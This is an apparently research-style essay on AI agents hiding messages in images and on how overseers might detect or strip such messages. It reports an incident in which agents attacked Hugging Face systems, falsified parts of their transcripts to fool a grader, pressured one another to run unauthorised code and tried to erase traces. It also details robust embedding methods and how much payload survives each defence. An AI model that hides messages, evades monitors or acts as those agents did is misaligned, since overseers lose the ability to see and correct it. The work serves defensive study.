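In his article on the message hidden in the stars, Dellinger wrote that OpenAI's agents had encoded information in images to get around restrictions during the Hugging Face attack. He linked to Forlini's 6 August article, which describes notes in files and later in directory names but does not mention images.

OpenAI's technical report supports part of the claim. Some agents could not fetch data from the internet directly, so they had an outside service display the data on a web page and return a screenshot. They extracted the data from the screenshot with text-recognition software or by decoding the pixels. In one instance, the data came from Hugging Face's servers and included working credentials for cloud storage.

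These images returned data to the agent that had requested it, or at least to the same test run. They did not carry messages between agents. To tell the others that the credentials worked, the agent posted a message on the board. OpenAI does not describe any attempt to make the images look innocent. Dellinger was therefore right that agents encoded information in images and that this helped them get around restrictions, but the technique was closer to converting data into an image than to hiding a message inside an ordinary one.

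OpenAI does not mention any inspection of images or say that anyone noticed them at the time. The alerts it describes came from network scanning, the server outage and unusual use of credentials, and it pieced together the rest afterwards. A steganalysis detector would probably have been little use, because the screenshots were not made by slightly changing the pixels of innocent images. Text-recognition software might have found some of the stolen data, since the agents used such software themselves.

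Another report, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026), is easy to confuse with this one. It described images among the things that leaked, but the encoded information it reported was in nearly a million links that agents had created.

### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to the agents' records by sharing the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. The board held at least 5,855 files, which agents had split into more than a million pieces. METR could decode only 4,489 of the files, and it ran or inspected far fewer. Most were compressed archives, which can contain images. METR does not report finding hidden messages in images or testing any images for them.

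The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on. METR noticed no lies but could not rule out that the model had misled them. It found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An overseer who asks a copy of the agents' model to look for hidden messages in their pictures takes the same risk.

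The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of them. Every case it found was a small and obvious test, but METR's automated search missed at least one case that METR knew about from other evidence. The agents were trying to fool an automatic grader that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide anything from people. Agents that did try to hide things from people might leave a much poorer record.

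Much of what is known comes from the agents' written reasoning. The agent that started the main board wrote "Could communicate via cache names!" before it posted anything. An agent that planned to hide messages in images might reveal its plan in the same way, but Eam and Skye fear that it could do the encoding without writing down any steps.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which a group of outside researchers published a month after OpenAI's and METR's reports, uses only public traces of the attack. The researchers say they found many previously unreported behaviours, including attempts by agents to remove traces of their work.

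Investigations like these can establish that something happens, but not how often. If investigators had a 1% chance of discovering each image that carries a hidden message, there would still be a 5% chance that they missed all of 300 such images (0.99^300). Nobody knows the real discovery rate, and it would be lowest for the best hiding methods. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that agents do not hide messages in images. It is stronger evidence against crude or frequent hiding, which someone would probably have noticed.

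### Planted instructions and malicious software

Outsiders can also use images to give instructions to an agent, as in two demonstrations from July 2026, GhostCommit and InkJect. Scanners that check only text missed the instructions because they were in the pixels, which the agent's model could read. These demonstrations show that the method can work, but not that criminals have adopted it.

The Hugging Face incident suggests that such an instruction could have a wide effect if it got through. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An agent that picked up an instruction from an image could pass it on in plain text, and other agents could then follow it without seeing the image.

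Criminals and spies use images to hide malicious software and its settings, often by simple methods. In 2014, the security company Malwarebytes described ZeusVM, a program for stealing from bank accounts that kept its settings in a JPEG photograph. The settings were extra data attached to the file, and comparing it with the original photograph, which was available online, exposed them. Detection is usually harder because a warden rarely has the original cover.

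Other attackers have altered the pixels. In 2016, the security company ESET reported on advertisements that hid malicious code in the values that control how transparent each pixel is. The code could not run until a script that came with the advertisement extracted it. In 2022, ESET described a spying group called Worok, whose software read hidden code from the last bits of pixels in PNG images. ESET found the program that extracted the code but none of the images. Another company, Avast, later found images that contained a payload.

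In the Worok case, the receiver's software revealed the method before anyone had a stego image to test. Similarly, in 2005 the FBI searched the home of two of the Russian spies it would arrest in 2010 and found a sheet of paper with a 27-character password. The password opened their steganography program.

### Ten payloads in a million images

Few organisations seem to inspect their agents' images closely. In September 2026, the PixelLeak finding showed that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal screenshots. The problem came from what was visible in the screenshots and did not require a hidden payload. An organisation that does not notice its agents publishing internal screenshots is unlikely to be testing images for hidden messages.

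Inspecting every image would create a different problem, which is false alarms. Suppose a company's agents exchange a million images a day and ten carry hidden messages. A detector that catches 90% of these images will find nine of the ten. The number of innocent images it flags depends on its false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent images flagged per day | All images flagged per day | Share of flagged images with a payload |
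|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 10,009 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 109 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 10 | 9 in 10 |

If an analyst needs five minutes for each flagged image, the first detector creates about 834 hours of work a day, enough for more than 100 people. The second creates about nine hours, which is roughly one person's job. The detection rate hardly affects this workload. Raising it from 90% to 100% would find one more payload a day and leave the false alarms unchanged.

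Measured error rates are closer to those in the first row than to those in the second. The winning detector in the first ALASKA contest, set to catch half of the stego images, would find five payloads a day here and raise about 7,100 false alarms.

A second detector could check the images that the first one flags. If it also had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, about 108 images a day would remain, eight of them with payloads. In practice, the errors would probably be related, because a chart that one detector trained on photographs wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by another.

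Grouping images by agent also helps. Suppose 1,000 agents send 1,000 images a day each, and all ten payloads come from one of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest agent would have about ten flagged images a day and the guilty one about 19. Around seven of the honest agents would also have 19 or more by chance. An overseer who investigated every agent with at least 19 flagged images would look at about eight agents instead of 10,009 images, with a roughly even chance of including the guilty one. After several days, the guilty agent would stand out much more clearly. This assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across agents, but an honest agent whose work involves unusual images could be flagged far more often than the rest.

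Payloads may also be much more common than ten in a million when agents collude on a large scale. The agents in the Hugging Face incident posted about 14,000 messages and files a day. If they had hidden each one in an image, among a million images a day, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 22,500 images instead of the usual 10,000, and more than half would have contained payloads. Even a mediocre detector could reveal collusion on that scale. But these figures assume that the detector catches 90% of the stego images, and a typical message on the board was only a line or two. Detectors based on rich models caught far fewer than 90% even with payloads about ten times as long.

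## Tests of defences that do not need to find the message

An active warden can alter every image that agents exchange without first deciding which ones look suspicious. This avoids the false alarms that overwhelm analysts when hidden messages are rare, but honest agents have to work with altered images. An overseer can also leave the images alone and look for a hidden message's effect on the agent that receives it. Researchers have measured how well the first approach works on images, but they have tested the second only on text.

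### Altering every image

This table lists the active warden's options, roughly from weakest to strongest. The order depends on the settings, since heavy compression does more damage than slight resizing.

| Step | Small pixel changes | Generator's random choices | Content-level code | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompress | Lost unless robust | Often unreadable | Survives | Smudged small text and thin lines |
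| Resize | Lost unless robust | Often unreadable | Survives unless the details are tiny | Loss of fine detail |
| Add noise or round off values | Lost if small | Weakened | Survives | Grain or bands of colour |
| Regenerate with a model | Mostly lost | Lost if the model changes enough | Mostly survives | Possible errors in text, numbers and faces |
| Replace with a description or data | Lost | Lost | Survives in whatever the replacement keeps | Loss of everything else in the picture |

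Even recompressing or resizing can stop many methods, including all the text-hiding methods that Sun and colleagues tested.

Rounding off pixel values has much the same purpose as adding noise, but the overseer can predict the damage exactly. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a program that does this to the pictures an agent sends. It keeps 64 of the 256 levels in each colour, so no value changes by more than two levels. Metere hid messages in the last or second-to-last bits of the blue values in a small test picture and measured the share of bits a receiver read correctly, which would be 50% by guessing.

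| Levels kept | Last bits read correctly | Second-to-last bits read correctly | Largest change to a value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 128 | 50.0% | 100% | 1 |
| 64 | 50.6% | 50.0% | 2 |
| 32 | 50.8% | 51.3% | 4 |
| 16 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 8 |

At 64 levels, both messages are gone and the picture looks the same. But Metere concedes that a sender could still get a message through by moving it up one more bit. Each further bit the overseer removes doubles the largest change, and at 16 levels the damage is visible.

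The overseer also has to apply the defence to every colour value. When Metere rounded only one randomly chosen colour in each pixel, two thirds of the blue values were unchanged, and the receiver still read 83% of the last bits correctly. With ideal error correction, the sender could still transmit about 0.35 bits per pixel, or about 44,000 bytes in a million-pixel picture.

An agent can also signal through the overall brightness of each picture. Metere's program rounds the average brightness to one of eight levels, which limits this signal to three bits per picture. Eliminating the signal would require making every picture equally bright. At three bits per picture, a ten-byte message would need 27 pictures. An agent that sends a screenshot every ten seconds would deliver them in under five minutes.

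The order of the pictures can also carry a payload. Four pictures have 24 possible orders, enough for about 4.6 bits. To remove this signal, the program sorts the pictures by their hashes, which are numbers computed from each file's contents. Metere concludes that nothing gets through, but this seems too strong, because the sender chooses the contents and so has some influence on the hashes. It would be safer for the overseer to put the pictures in a random order.

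Pictures with a digital signature from an approved source, such as a chart-drawing program, skip all this treatment, so legitimate charts arrive undamaged. However, the signature proves only which program drew the chart, so a signed chart can still contain a content-level code if the agent supplied the numbers.

### Regenerating the picture

A diffusion model can redraw an existing picture by adding noise to it and then removing the noise. The new picture looks much like the old one, but the model has replaced the fine detail. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (2023) used an early version of this method to remove pictures hidden inside other pictures. It also introduced a way to judge such methods by both how well they remove the hidden information and the quality of the resulting image.

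Regeneration works even on watermarks, which are designed to survive ordinary processing. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing* (2025) reports that recovery of such marks falls from nearly 100% to about chance. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) found that regeneration could erase robust watermarks while preserving the picture's visible content. That may be good enough for an illustration but not for a screenshot of an invoice, where one wrong digit matters more than a slight blur.

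Frants and Agaian (2025) looked for a gentler treatment in *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways*. Their method adds a little noise to the picture, calculates which small change would most disturb a diffusion model's attempt to restore the original, makes that change and then removes the noise in one step. They tried it on 64 pictures made with Pulsar, the scheme underlying *Assemblage*, and compared it with simpler treatments. The typical changes below are in grey levels, converted from their reported measure of image quality. A similarity of 1 means that the picture is identical to the original.

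| Treatment | Messages that failed | Typical change | Similarity (SSIM) | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0 | 1.000 | 0.3 ms |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89% | 1.7 levels | 0.989 | 1.8 ms |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 3.4 levels | 0.967 | 1.7 ms |
| Shrink by an eighth and re-enlarge | 59% | 3.9 levels | 0.964 | 2.0 ms |
| Light blur | 13% | 3.1 levels | 0.980 | 2.1 ms |
| Stronger blur | 100% | 7.7 levels | 0.870 | 2.1 ms |
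| One diffusion step | 8% | 0.8 levels | 0.997 | 28 ms |
| Diffusion step with targeted change | 98% | 1.2 levels | 0.994 | 83 ms |

The targeted change stopped nearly every message and damaged the pictures less than JPEG compression did. A single diffusion step without the targeted change was almost useless, so regeneration has to alter the picture substantially or in the right places. For a company whose agents exchange a million pictures a day, the targeted method would take one graphics processor about 23 hours, while JPEG compression would take half an hour. These estimates are based on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and larger ones would take longer.

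Frants and Agaian gave the defender an advantage by using the same model that had made the pictures, which an overseer would often not know. They tested only one hiding scheme. Their payloads were about 13 times as long as the average that Jois and colleagues fitted into similar pictures, and 29% of the bits were wrong even without treatment.

They counted a message as delivered if at most 48% of its bits were wrong. A failed message was therefore close to random, but may still be able to carry a short signal. After the targeted treatment, the average error was 48.6% over 65,536 bits. If the errors were independent and the difference from 50% was not due to chance, ideal error correction could deliver about 40 bits per picture, or a ten-byte signal across two pictures.

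### Robust embedding

Senders can respond by sending less data in a form more likely to survive, for example by spreading each bit over many pixels. Suppose the sender raises 10,000 pixels by one grey level for a 1 and lowers them by one for a 0, and that these pixels naturally vary by about ten levels in ways the receiver can't predict. Averaging the pixels reduces this variation to 0.1 levels, a tenth of the sender's change. If the overseer adds noise of five levels, the variation in the average rises only to 0.11. A million-pixel picture has room for 100 such bits, enough for the ten-byte signal.

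Real methods often hide data in an image's coarse features rather than its last bits, because compression and smoothing mostly leave those features intact. In *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026), last-bit hiding worked perfectly on untouched images, while a method that used coarse features had only 3% to 22% of its bits wrong after smoothing. *RFNNS* (2025) hid a whole picture at 1.5 bits per pixel. JPEG compression at a quality of 70 raised the typical error in the recovered picture from 5 grey levels to 11, compared with 65 for an older method. For charts, *VisGuard* concluded that earlier methods either could not resist tampering or could hide only limited information.

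Schemes that hide a payload in a generator's starting numbers can also become more robust. When Bauer and colleagues compressed their pictures at a JPEG quality of 50, only 17% of messages arrived intact, but 96.6% of the bits were correct. Halving the pictures' width and height left 50% of messages intact and 99.2% of bits correct. Stronger error correction could therefore recover most of the lost messages, though the payload would have to be shorter.

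Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization*, improved how the receiver recovers the message. Their sender hides one encrypted bit in the sign of each of Stable Diffusion's 16,384 starting numbers. This gives 0.0625 bits per pixel, a low rate they chose for robustness. The receiver estimates the generator's internal version of the picture, turns the estimate into pixels, compares these with the picture that arrived and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference. It repeats this about 100 times before working back to the starting numbers. The security proof still holds because these steps happen after the picture has arrived.

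The last column below is a calculation from their results, assuming ideal error correction and independent errors.

| File format | Bits right before refinement | Bits right after refinement | Payload that could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 92.9% | 98.5% | 1,820 bytes |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 1,630 bytes |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 87.8% | 92.7% | 1,280 bytes |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 84.2% | 88.2% | 980 bytes |

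For a ten-byte signal, the sender could repeat each bit about 200 times in one picture, and a majority vote would almost always recover the signal even after the heaviest compression in the table. *DTAMS* (2026) reports even higher accuracy for another scheme, with at least 97% of the bits correct after JPEG compression at qualities of 90 and 70, compared with about 60% for a rival scheme. Compression that destroys Pulsar's payloads is therefore not a general defence. Li and colleagues did not test regeneration, which might do much more damage.

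When a sender modifies an existing image, making the message more robust also makes it easier to detect and reduces the payload. A good steganalysis network should easily detect a change of one level in every pixel. An overseer can therefore combine the two defences by altering images, which forces the sender to use stronger signals, and then testing for those signals. This doesn't work against Li and colleagues' scheme if its proof holds.

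### When the picture's meaning carries the message

A content-level code can survive any alteration that preserves the picture's meaning, even a faithful redrawing, because the receiver reads the payload from facts about the scene, such as which building is tallest.

Replacing an image with a text description can remove a code hidden in details that the legitimate task doesn't need. If the overseer replaces a night scene with "a city under a starry sky", the receiver can no longer read a code in the heights of the stars. But the receiver also loses the picture, so this defence is unusable when the agent has to lay out an illustrated page.

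Removing a hidden message is harder when the receiver needs the picture's details. Suppose an agent sends a chart with ten bars, each showing a whole number up to 100, and can choose the last digits without anyone noticing an error. Each digit can carry 3.3 bits, so the chart can carry 33 bits. Converting the chart to a table preserves all of them. Rounding the numbers to the nearest ten would remove them, but also precision that the receiver might need. Where possible, it is better for the overseer to draw the chart from trusted data, so that the agent cannot choose the digits.

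The overseer's own program should also write any description, because a colluding agent could hide a payload in its choice of words. Metere tested a program that replaces each set of synonyms with one standard word, and the receiver's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 52%. He did not measure a stronger option, which is to have a language model rewrite the whole text.

An overseer can change what an image shows. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) tested this on pictures in which the position of an orange box carried the message. Each of the four possible positions had a different meaning, such as a meeting time. This message survives ordinary regeneration, but the overseer's program found the box, removed it and put another in a different place. The share of messages that arrived correctly fell from 100% to 0%, while the three image-quality scores hardly changed.

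This worked because the overseer knew that the box mattered. But 0% is not the best possible result. A receiver who knows that the program always moves the box can rule out its new position, which leaves three possibilities instead of four and reveals about 0.4 bits. Choosing among all four positions at random would reveal nothing, although a quarter of the messages would arrive correctly by chance. Honest users would also find their boxes in the wrong place, which the quality scores do not measure.

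### Measuring what a message is good for

Hidden messages usually serve a purpose, so the overseer can look for their effect. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare how much a message helps its intended receiver with how much it helps a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both models do the same task with and without the message. The steganographic gap is

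gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀),

where R₁ and R₀ are the receiver's best achievable scores with and without the message, and S₁ and S₀ are the sentinel's. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain, R₁ − R₀, gives a normalised gap. It is 1 if only the receiver benefits and 0 if both benefit equally.

Suppose two agents have agreed to meet at one of four places, and one sends the other a picture that secretly shows which. Without the picture, the receiver and the sentinel each guess correctly 25% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 95% of the time and the sentinel 30%. The receiver gains 70 percentage points and the sentinel 5, so the gap is 65 points and the normalised gap is 0.93.

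This can work even if the hiding method is perfectly secure, meaning that the images alone reveal nothing. A receiver with the key still acts differently depending on the payload, and the gap measures that difference. The gap depends on how useful the message is rather than how long it is, so a single bit can produce a large gap even though a statistical detector has almost no chance of finding that bit.

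Anwar and colleagues tested the measure only on text, mostly on reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In one experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips and use code words for heads and tails. The same model wrote the reasoning and later used it, so it was both sender and receiver. When the receiver used four code words and the sentinel could decode none of them, the normalised gap was 0.92. The gap fell to 0.29 when the sentinel could decode two of the words, and to about zero when the sentinel and receiver were the same model.

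A sentinel with more time to reason often worked out the code words, which reduced the gap. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to paraphrase the reasoning so that the sentinel could use it, without changing the receiver's answers. This nearly eliminated the gap. This is encouraging because the paraphrases exposed the hidden information instead of destroying it.

The measure depends heavily on the task the overseer chooses. Disguising the words in a mathematical argument but leaving the numbers readable produced a gap near zero for solving the problem, but a large one for finding out whether the text mentioned that the model was being tested. An overseer who chooses the wrong task may therefore miss the message.

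A code that any capable model can read does not count as steganography under this definition. In another experiment, a model learned to reveal loan decisions through the tone of its summaries, but the sentinel could use the tone too, so there was no positive gap. There would probably be no positive gap for the message in the stars either if the sentinel were another copy of Fable 5.1. A sentinel that is too weak causes the opposite error, because a large gap may then reflect only a difference in ability.

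### What a test on images would need

The overseer must intercept a message, show it to both models and observe their responses somewhere safe. The message's effect must appear before the test ends, and the task must have known correct answers. A receiver that stores an instruction and acts on it a month later would pass, and so might one that deliberately does badly when it suspects a test. Anwar and colleagues argue that a receiver doing badly on purpose would have to match the sentinel's performance, which is harder if it doesn't know which sentinel the overseer uses.

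For images, the overseer would have to replay the exact files, because recompressing them could remove the payload before the test. The receiver would need its usual memory and tools, including any key, and the sentinel would need equally good vision and the same tools apart from the key. A convincing experiment would cover all three payload places and include many ordinary images to measure false alarms. The overseer could also show the receiver each picture before and after sanitisation. If the receiver performed worse with the sanitised version, sanitisation had removed useful detail, although that detail might just have been small text.

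Rare payloads remain hard to detect this way. On a yes-or-no task with accuracy near 50%, reliably measuring a gap of five percentage points takes roughly 1,800 images. If only one image in 100 carries a payload, and that payload raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100%, the average gap is half a percentage point and the test takes about 180,000 images. Testing only the images that precede an agent's most suspicious actions would take far fewer.

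### Looking for collusion from outside

An overseer often can't replay an agent that belongs to another organisation. The detector that Ghanem designed for this case combines five kinds of evidence:

- whether an agent's messages predict outcomes, such as who wins an auction, across repeated runs
- whether the link between agents and outcomes disappears when the analyst shuffles the agents' identities
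- whether the wording differs from that of honest agents
- whether the timing of messages and actions is unusual
- whether the order and contents of tool calls are unusual

The planned experiments involve 4 to 16 agents that bid for contracts, review one another's work or check code. The colluders send one to three bits per round and repeatedly change their code to lower the detector's score. Ghanem sets the alarm threshold on runs without collusion, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%. The 0.1% rate requires at least 999 such runs.

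He plans to compare the detector with random guessing, a language model that reads the full record, earlier collusion detectors and a search for unusual patterns in who interacts with whom. He would also paraphrase the messages to see whether that breaks the channel. A detector that can read the models' internal activity would serve as an upper limit.

The detector has no measured error rates yet. Ghanem labels every number in his results tables an illustrative placeholder, so the paper proposes an experiment and provides no evidence that the detector works. The design also doesn't cover images.

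Adding images would require more than attaching a steganalysis network. If the agents encrypt their payloads properly, the pictures will not predict outcomes for anyone without the key, so the first kind of evidence will disappear. The agents' actions may still be more closely coordinated than those of honest agents, and the shuffling test could detect this without finding anything in the pictures. Honest agents that see the same public chart may also act alike, so a trial would need complete image files from both honest and colluding groups doing the same work.
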